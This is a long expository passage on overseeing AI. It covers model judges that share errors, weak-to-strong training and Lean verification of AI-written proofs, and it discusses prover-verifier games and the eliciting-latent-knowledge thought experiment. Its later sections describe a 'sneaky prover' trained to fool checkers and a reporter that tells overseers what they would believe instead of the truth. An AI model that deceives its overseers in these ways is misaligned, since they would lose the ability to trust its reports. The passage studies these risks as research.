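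Convergence of this kind need not reduce what a team can achieve, as with the networks that learned from human similarity judgements. In the earlier example of a 95% AI and an 80% person with independent errors, only the AI is right on 19% of items. If the person learns to answer a quarter of those correctly, her accuracy rises to almost 85%, while the opportunity stays at 4% and the best-choice ceiling at 99%.

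The share of disagreements in which the AI is right also falls from about 83% to about 78%, so her objections deserve more attention than before. But if the lesson also made her miss a quarter of the items that only she had right, the opportunity would fall to 3% and the ceiling to 98%.

The grandmaster study can't show whether this happened, because it treated AlphaZero's move as correct in every puzzle. That assumption is usually safe in chess, where engines make so few mistakes that people have little to contribute. Learning from a machine can still leave gaps in a person's skill. People who trained with early chess computers became better players, but they didn't learn to exploit typical human mistakes, because the computers didn't make them.

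The main benefit for an overseer would be being able to judge moves that used to be incomprehensible. A grandmaster who has learned why AlphaZero provokes a pawn move can ask whether the reason applies in a new position. Before, they could only accept or reject the engine's advice. Schut and colleagues tested whether players could find such moves, which is harder in one respect than recognising them, but not whether players could tell a sound plan from an unsound one. They could have tested this by showing players AlphaZero's plans mixed with similar plans that fail, before and after the lesson.

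The forum post *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects the method to the wider problem of finding out what a superhuman system knows. It cites Collin Burns's argument that methods that don't rely on human labels should continue to work as systems surpass people. AlphaZero is an easy case in one important way, because its preferences are a good guide to winning and anyone can check this by playing out the games. The method extracts whatever distinguishes the plans a system prefers from the ones it rejects. If a system preferred plans for a bad reason, the method could teach people to find those plans attractive, unless they had another way to judge the results.

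## Language models that judge and train other language models

Two language models may judge alike from the start, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods, whereas the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often only after studying them. Developers also have one language model mark another's answers or label the examples on which another trains. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) calls both practices "AI oversight" and studies what happens when the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

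### Measuring which mistakes two models share

Error consistency, the κ of earlier sections, counts two models as alike on a question whenever both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. It also ignores each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues' measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), instead compares the probabilities the models assign to every answer option. CAPA uses the same formula, $(c_{obs} - c_{exp})/(1 - c_{exp})$, but defines $c_{obs}$ and $c_{exp}$ differently.

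Here $c_{obs}$ is how often the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. The agreement to expect from unrelated models is

$$c_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\cdot \text{average of } \frac{1}{n-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer and $n$ is the number of options in a question. The last factor assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

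Suppose two fully confident models answer questions with four options and get the same half wrong. Their error consistency is 1. If they always choose the same wrong option, CAPA is also 1, but if they always choose different wrong options, it is 0.25.

An example from the paper shows the effect of the probabilities. Two models answer two questions, each with options A and B:

| Correct answer | Model 1's probabilities for A and B | Model 2's probabilities for A and B | Chance of the same answer |
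|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| B | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 |

Both models favour A both times, so they are right or wrong together, and their error consistency is 1. But $c_{obs}$ is only 0.61. Each model gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.55, so $c_{exp}$ is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and CAPA is 0.105 / 0.495 = 0.21.

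A drawback of this sensitivity to probabilities is that CAPA can rise when models become more confident, even if their preferred answers stay the same. By the same formula, Model 1 compared with itself has a CAPA of only 0.49, because it is unsure of its answers.

### Judges that pass mistakes they would make themselves

To test judges, Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects. They gave each question to 39 models twice, once with answer options and once without, and calculated CAPA values from the multiple-choice answers. Nine models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, then judged, without an answer key, whether each free-text answer was right.

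All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble capable judges and also deserve higher scores. Controlling for accuracy left a correlation of 0.60 to 0.65 for the five smaller judges and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones, and it was statistically significant for every judge.

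For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. This probably overstates the judge's bias toward a related model somewhat, because Goel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models did better on free-text questions than their multiple-choice scores would suggest. Controlling for multiple-choice accuracy can't remove that advantage.

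They call the effect "affinity bias", after the tendency of recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge with no such preference can still produce the effect, because without an answer key it will pass a mistake that it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows this with judges that mark another model's answer as correct whenever it matches their own. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer.

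In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 37 models that solved problems and checked each other's solutions on nine benchmarks. Models more often accepted wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Checking worked best between models from different families and worst when a model checked itself. Stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% or 2% of those from two older families.

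### What a different judge gets wrong

A judge that differs from the model it evaluates can make the opposite mistake and reject correct work. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its judge would answer 80 correctly. If the judge marks the model's answers as right when they match its own and wrong otherwise, it rejects at least 10 correct answers, because it is wrong on 20 questions and the model is wrong on at most 10 of those.

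| Errors of the model and the judge | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| As many in common as possible | 10 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Independent | 18 of 90 | 2 of 10 |
| None in common | 20 of 90 | 0 of 10 |

The judge gives 20 wrong verdicts in every row, one for each question it would get wrong itself. Similarity changes only whether it makes those mistakes by accepting bad answers or by rejecting good ones. A judge less similar to the model it judges is therefore safer where accepting a bad answer is much worse than rejecting a good one, as it often is in safety work, but it rejects more good answers. When questions have more than two options, a less similar judge has another advantage, because a judge with the wrong answer will still correctly reject a different wrong answer.

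*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* provides the clearest evidence that judges reject good work because it differs from their own. It found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. A judge that can rely only on its own answers can't give credit for a correct answer it would have missed. However, the result doesn't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the judges' lower accuracy.

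Language models may also reject correct work because its methods are unfamiliar. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, found that they sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition mathematics because of uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models that rejected correct code after misreading the specification or adding requirements to it. These errors have less to do with differences between author and reviewer, since a reviewer could make them with code from any author.

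Accepting wrong answers still seems to be the more common failure. It made up 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best judges in *SLMJury*. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), wrong acceptances outnumbered unfounded objections for every pairing of models, including those with a weak judge. In at least 89% of the wrong acceptances on one set of visual puzzles, the judge adopted the other model's proposed rule and went through its worked examples but didn't test the rule on the remaining grid. A judge can therefore lose its independence by following the other model's reasoning, much as the fact-checkers and safety raters did.

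The advice to choose a different judge also depends on how much it matters if the judge rejects good work. Lu and colleagues measure a checker's value by comparing the accuracy of the answers it accepts with the accuracy of all the solver's answers. By this measure, a checker that rejects all the wrong answers and half the correct ones is perfect, because the solver can try again, but it would be a poor checker of work that is hard to repeat.

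### Learning from a weaker teacher

Language models can also oversee each other by supplying training labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this as a way to study how people might supervise AI more capable than themselves. They replaced the human supervisor with a small model and proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
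2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to estimate how well it could do with perfect supervision.

The large model usually did better than its teacher. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the difference between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy it achieved when trained on correct labels. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for confident answers, even ones that contradicted the teacher. Results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

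Burns and colleagues attribute the gain to elicitation, in which the labels bring out knowledge the student already has. Goel and colleagues suggest that the student also acquires knowledge that only the teacher had. They paired each of four weak models (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three stronger ones (7 to 9 billion) and trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
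|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher, trained on correct answers | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |
| Best-choice ceiling for the last model and the teacher | 89.2% |

*Calculated from the accuracy gaps that Goel and colleagues report.*

The less similar the teacher and student were before training, the more the student gained (a correlation of −0.85 between CAPA and the gain). The accuracy gap between them probably explains most of this correlation, since a student that starts far behind its teacher has more to learn and is also less similar to it. Controlling for that gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

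The best-choice ceiling shows how much the teacher could add. The teacher was right on about 2.9% of items that a student trained on correct answers got wrong. The student trained on the teacher's labels got 42.2% of these items right, and Goel and colleagues attribute that entirely to knowledge from the teacher, which seems too strong. The tasks ask for a choice between two answers, and two training runs of the same model won't make exactly the same errors, so the student would get some of these items right without learning anything from the teacher. Elicitation is the better-supported part of the explanation. Where the teacher was wrong but the student trained on correct answers was right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time.

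Under the argument for conflict, this training counts as convergence because it rewards the student for giving the teacher's answers. Yet it produced a model better than either the teacher or the original student, so the student must have corrected more of the teacher's mistakes than it added of its own, although Burns and colleagues found that students copy some of their teachers' mistakes. A teacher also needs to be good, not only different from its student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree, but finds that a poor teacher limits what the student can achieve.

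### Whether stronger models err more alike

If judging and training both work better when models differ, it matters whether models are becoming more alike. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from a public leaderboard, using MMLU-Pro and a set of hard reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models were clearly more similar to each other, as measured by CAPA. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

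Greater confidence may explain some of that last difference. Goel and colleagues found these instruction-trained models overconfident, and confidence raises CAPA. But they report consistent trends with other measures, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same trend by counting how often two models choose the same wrong option. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more, even after allowing for shared developers and designs. Models from different companies may not be independent either. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

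Studies of newer models also find many shared mistakes:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weak models could also have dragged the vote down.
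- *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated verification, cites a finding that nine frontier judges together carry only about two effective votes.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found them wrong in the same places, even when it used the vendors' higher-tier models. Both kinds tended to give lower marks than human raters.

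Some of this similarity may come from the tests. CAPA's calculation of chance agreement assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. If one wrong option misleads almost everyone, models will agree on it more often than this predicts, even if they are alike in no other way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects an even baseline for a related reason, which is that models favour options in certain positions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest shared pattern in the results of 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, but this pattern depended on one small model.

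Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, object that CAPA also counts agreement on correct answers, while oversight depends on what happens when a model fails. They compared 38 recent models on ten benchmarks, using only questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong. For each question, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were. Pairs still shared more mistakes than this baseline predicted. The excess was about half as large for pairs whose open-ended writing differed most in its sequential patterns as for pairs whose writing differed least. The analysis adjusts for accuracy, so it supports the claim that models share mistakes but does not test whether stronger models share more.

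Wrong answer keys alone could produce the CAPA trend. If 4% of a test's answers are wrong, two perfect models will each score 96% and appear to share every mistake, while weaker models will also make many real mistakes that differ from model to model. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) presents a method for finding such questions, which flags those that stronger models are more likely to get "wrong". Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Nobody appears to have recalculated the CAPA trend after removing such questions.

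Models that are similar on multiple-choice tests may also be less alike when they judge longer work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined how GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 checked the work of AI agents against lists of requirements, and found that their errors differed greatly from model to model. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding, often treating optional conditions as compulsory, but more lenient about research reports, while Claude was strict about both. Models that share factual misconceptions may still interpret instructions differently.

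There is strong evidence that current models share many mistakes, but weaker evidence that greater capability makes them more alike. Even if tempting wrong options cause much of the overlap, a second model that picks the same wrong option is still a poor check on the first. The cause matters more when deciding whether a person would be a better check, because those options may mislead people too.

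### From model judges to human overseers

The case for a human overseer is that a model's errors overlap less with people's than with another model's, as Shi and colleagues found. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example of a bias that adding more AI judges would not remove. When language models rated another model's behaviour, their ratings matched that model's description of itself in a way that human ratings of the same samples did not. The AI judges' ratings of verbosity also correlated more strongly with length (0.87) than people's did (0.44). A panel of AI judges could therefore agree with one another and still miss what people notice, though these differences don't show that the human ratings were more accurate.

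Goel and colleagues' results apply only partly to people. The results are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. CAPA also compares answers, so it doesn't measure whether an overseer understands the system. The judges received a question and an answer, but no record of where the other model tends to fail. They had no team model like the one that helped Marvin's users, so the experiment can't show whether an overseer with such knowledge would need to judge differently from the system.

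The training results may overstate how well models would learn from human teachers. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, possibly because one model's errors are hard for another to imitate. Human errors may be easier to imitate, since language models learn from so much human writing. A very capable model trained on human labels might learn to predict what its supervisors would say, including their mistakes, instead of giving the answer best supported by the information it has. This could happen even if its own errors were quite unlike theirs before training.

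Human judges share the main weakness of model judges if they can only compare the AI's answers with their own. They will reject correct answers they would have missed, and as AI becomes more accurate than they are, these answers will make up a growing share of their disagreements with it.

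## Checking work that the overseer could not have produced

People who can check an answer only by comparing it with their own will keep rejecting correct answers that they would have missed. In mathematics, there is often another way to check. Someone who could never have found a proof may still be able to follow it line by line, and a computer can check each line of a proof that is too long for anyone to read.

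### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check the mathematical arguments written in it. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software. Rewriting ordinary mathematics in such a language, known as formalisation, takes three steps:

1. A person or an AI writes the definitions and the statement of the theorem.
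2. The person or AI writes a proof in which every step follows from an axiom, a definition or an earlier result by a fixed rule of logic.
3. A small program called the kernel goes through the steps and accepts the proof only if none is missing or invalid.

The kernel's result doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof. The author may have guessed it, spent years on it or used ideas that no person understands. An overseer therefore doesn't need to share the AI's task model, or even know where the AI tends to go wrong.

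The overseer still has to trust the kernel, which can have bugs like any other program. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Lean also works quite differently from an AI model because it checks by applying rules literally, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

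People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant to prove. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the code mistakenly defined a "prime" as any odd number, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because every even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1. The kernel uses only the definition in the code, not the usual meaning of "prime." Lean's conventions can also give a formula that looks right a different meaning. In its subtraction of natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 is 0.

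Checking a formal statement is usually far less work than checking its proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a 249-page document whose results all came with Lean proofs. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post from the company noze (2026), points out that a reader could compare twelve formal statements with the document's claims instead of reading all 249 pages.

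The gap was much larger for the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper.

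A day later, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. Certifying the statement required people who understood the hypothesis and the relevant definitions, but nobody had to follow the 17 million lines.

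A certified proof may leave people with little understanding of why the theorem is true. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* predicted that mathematicians would spend months figuring out how the proof works. People can rely on the theorem without that understanding, but they need it to extend the method.

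People can also still disagree about what a theorem means after its proof has been checked. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics. It called this part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code with a validation and an assessment.

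In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit argues that OpenAI's proof establishes only "weak existence", which the official description of the problem excludes. A proof of weak existence shows that a sequence of approximations has some limit but doesn't establish the limit's important properties. If Woit is right, the code could pass every check and still not answer the part of the question that OpenAI said it did. Only someone who knows what "existence" means in this problem can settle the matter.

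### The 722 manuscripts

Formalisation can also take a lot of work. When an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that this was mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. A developer that publishes many results at once may therefore formalise only some of them.

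On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that the release includes Lean versions of "many" of the proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

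Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. None of them had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger thezvi (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A Lean proof can't rule out all of these faults, since the accompanying paper may still misstate the theorem or cite the wrong source.

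Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is weak evidence that the rest are sound, because few people may have read them closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also asked another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, and its reply described at least one of the high-profile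 results as "a serious hallucination". This reply is hard to interpret, because a weaker model may reject a correct proof that it couldn't have found.

Experts made more progress with a result about the zeta function that is weaker than the Riemann Hypothesis. One manuscript claims that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and another claims this for 11/12. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) says that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that one of the reviewers, Alexander Dunn, believed by late October that the 11/12 manuscript was correct. The proof was probably easier to follow because it drew on techniques that Dunn had helped develop and because someone had edited the text for readability. When no machine can verify a proof,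 it helps to have an overseer whose task model overlaps with the AI's.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, because he sees this as part of open science. Such a list could also improve mathematicians' team model. If they knew which kinds of problem the model fails to solve, they could decide which unformalised proofs to read first.

### When the paper and the code differ

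A paper's argument can be wrong even when the Lean proof that accompanies it is valid, so readers can't assume that Lean has checked the argument in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants to prove that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The user's proof incorrectly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the polynomial is 1 but this product is −1. When the user asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted.

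They found similar differences in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper and Lean code for its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. At one point, the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so the code doesn't prove the paper's stronger bound. Another estimate has a different bound and method of proof in the Lean code.

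Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper's argument is correct. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The theorem may therefore be proven, even though the paper still needs ordinary review.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that this task is harder than deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Because the result is about all possible texts, it doesn't prevent experts from comparing one paper with one piece of code, but it suggests that they can't expect a general tool to do it for them.

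The mismatch matters to an overseer who reads the paper to understand the AI's work. Lean verifies the theorem, but the explanation may describe a different proof from the one Lean checked.

### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

Most of what an overseer has to judge, such as advice or a plan, has no formal language and no kernel. One alternative is to train a model to write in a way that is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this property legibility. They found that training a model only to reach correct answers can make its solutions harder to follow. To counter this, they trained models in three roles, using mathematical problems with known answers:

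- The verifier, a small model, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- The helpful prover, a larger model, earns its reward by writing correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- The sneaky prover earns its reward by writing incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The training alternates between the verifier and the provers. The sneaky prover exposes the verifier's weaknesses. Without it, the verifier might learn to accept anything that looks like a careful solution, and training would then not push the helpful prover to write solutions that can really be checked. Each round gives the verifier more deceptive mistakes to learn from. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

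Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to check solutions in a limited time. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though the verifier in training was a small model and not a person. This suggests that people and the small verifier find similar things hard to check. Unlike in most of the earlier cases, it is useful here for the two judges to be alike, because the small model has to stand in for the person. Training against the verifier would do little about mistakes that it catches easily but people miss.

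People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the training made the helpful prover easier to check but also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. The method can help an overseer only if the developer deploys the helpful prover, and the overseer can't confirm this just by finding the solutions convincing.

Legibility also costs some accuracy. A helpful prover earns nothing for a correct solution that the verifier rejects, so it has less reason to learn methods that are too hard for the verifier to follow. Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how much people gain as checkers. Suppose two models each attempt 100 problems, and a person decides which answers to accept:

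| | Correct answers | Accepted by the person, correct | Accepted by the person, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only for accuracy | 90 | 63 | 5 |
| Model trained for legibility | 80 | 72 | 4 |

*Invented figures. The person accepts 70% of the first model's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and 90% and 20% of the second model's.*

When the person checks the answers, the less accurate model gives them more correct answers to use and fewer wrong ones. If they accepted every answer unchecked, the more accurate model would be better, with 10 wrong answers instead of 20.

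Developers might limit this drawback by having one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and another rewrite the solution for the checker. Formalisation already resembles this. Mint reports that OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. In mathematics, the checker can judge the rewritten proof by itself, because its validity doesn't depend on how the first model reasoned. But if an overseer wants to know why an AI chose a plan, or whether it expects the plan to cause harm, a rewritten account is useful only if it matches what the AI computed.

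Overseers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was becoming less readable, which makes it harder to check work this way.

### A guarded diamond and a tampered camera

An AI could also give answers that are easy to understand but false. Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain this problem with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery, and the diamond's owners watch through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, has learned to forecast what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to the owners.

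Some of those actions might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor may have to represent both the theft and the tampering. Its internal state would then contain the information that the diamond is gone, but the owners see only the footage.

The owners therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where they believe they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues worry about which of two reporters this would produce. A direct translator finds the information about the diamond in the predictor's state and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what the footage will show and answers with what a person watching it would conclude.

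| What happens | What people watching believe | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it and the camera works | It has gone | It has gone | It has gone |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera in a way people notice | It has gone | It has gone | It has gone |
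| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera in a way people can't notice | It is there | It has gone | It is there |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, where people mark the wrong answer as correct. If the training includes such cases, it penalises the translator for giving the right answer. If it leaves them out, both reporters get full marks.

More tests of the same kind can't help. For any case $x$, let $h(x)$ be the answer people would give and $t(x)$ the answer that the predictor's knowledge supports. People mark a report as correct if it equals $h(x)$. A perfect human simulator always reports $h(x)$, so it gets full marks on every set of cases. The translator reports $t(x)$, so it loses a mark wherever people are mistaken. Choosing the reporter with the better marks therefore never favours the translator.

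The human simulator is also no use to an overseer as a partner, because it is wrong on exactly the items that people get wrong and so can never correct them. Its answers match the overseers' judgments, but the AI as a whole doesn't judge as people do, because the predictor still contains information they lack. The take-over test from the chess experiments wouldn't reveal this difference either, since a guard could take over the vault's controls and run them smoothly after the diamond had gone.

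### Ways to favour the translator

An obvious reply is to give people better evidence, such as more cameras, expert markers or help from other AI systems, so that they can mark more of the difficult cases correctly. This may be enough for many practical purposes, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that would still work if the AI found a form of tampering that defeated all the new safeguards. The disagreement is partly about whether oversight has to be safe in the worst case or only in the cases people expect.

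Training might also favour the translator because it is simpler. If the predictor already represents where the diamond is, a translator only has to find that information and report it, while a human simulator has to model how a person interprets a video. This argument is plausible if the predictor represents the diamond roughly as people do. If it represents the vault very differently, the translation could become long and complicated, while the model of a human observer would stay about the same size. The simulator might then be simpler.

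Some entries in a prize contest run by Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, suggested rewarding the reporter for responding to more than the footage. *ELK prize results* describes two worlds that look identical on camera, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answers in both because it relies on what people would see, whereas a direct translator gives different ones. A training method could reward this difference without anyone knowing which world was which. But a reporter could earn the reward by basing its answers on some other hidden fact, such as the temperature of the vault, and still mislead people about the diamond.

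Others doubt that imperfect marking must produce a human simulator. A reply to the forum post *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* argues that training strengthens whatever computations happened to lead to a reward, rather than searching through every possible reporter for the one with the highest marks. A network that began by translating honestly, and rarely lost marks for it, might therefore go on translating. This weakens the claim that training will inevitably produce a simulator, but it gives developers no way to tell which reporter they have. It is similarly encouraging that the strong students in weak-to-strong training corrected some of their weak teachers' mistakes, but that result doesn't help developers identify their reporter either.

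Researchers have also tried to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) used models trained to give systematically wrong answers in certain contexts. Simple classifiers called probes, applied to the models' internal activity, could often recover the right answer even when the model's output was wrong. A network can therefore contain a usable representation of the truth that its answers don't reveal.

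The experiment is easier than the vault problem because the researchers already knew the correct answers and could check the probes against them. A probe trained on answers that people believe could be a human simulator, since a network that has learned from human writing may represent what people think as well as what is true. Many other ways of mapping a network's activity onto words could also agree with every answer people have marked but disagree elsewhere.

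### Shared concepts or a faithful translation

Solving Christiano and colleagues' problem doesn't require people to understand everything the AI knows. In a discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra said that a solution should work even if people couldn't comprehend how a thief took a diamond from a vault, as long as they could understand the outcome. The owners know what it means for the diamond to be in the vault, so they need only a truthful answer about whether it is there.

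The two sides must therefore share the concepts in the question, or have concepts close enough to translate between them. Mathematicians similarly understood the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, though nobody understood the 17 million lines. But the kernel tests a proof without relying on what people believe about it. The owners of the vault have no such test of the reporter, so they also need some reason to think that its translation is faithful.

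Some questions may have no clear answer even when the predictor's knowledge is translated faithfully. Suppose the machinery in the vault replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with identical atoms from elsewhere. The predictor might track every atom without settling whether this is the same diamond, because the owners have never decided what "the same diamond" means. A good reporter would describe the replacement and let the owners decide. The hiring example has the same difficulty if the employer has never decided exactly what "competence" means.

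In other cases people may lack a concept they need to ask the right question. An owner who has never heard of camera tampering may ask only whether the diamond is visible, and the truthful answer would be yes. Teaching people new concepts, as Schut and colleagues tried with the grandmasters, could help them ask better questions. They could learn what tampering is without learning to forecast camera footage, but they would still depend on the reporter to tell them when the tampering had happened.
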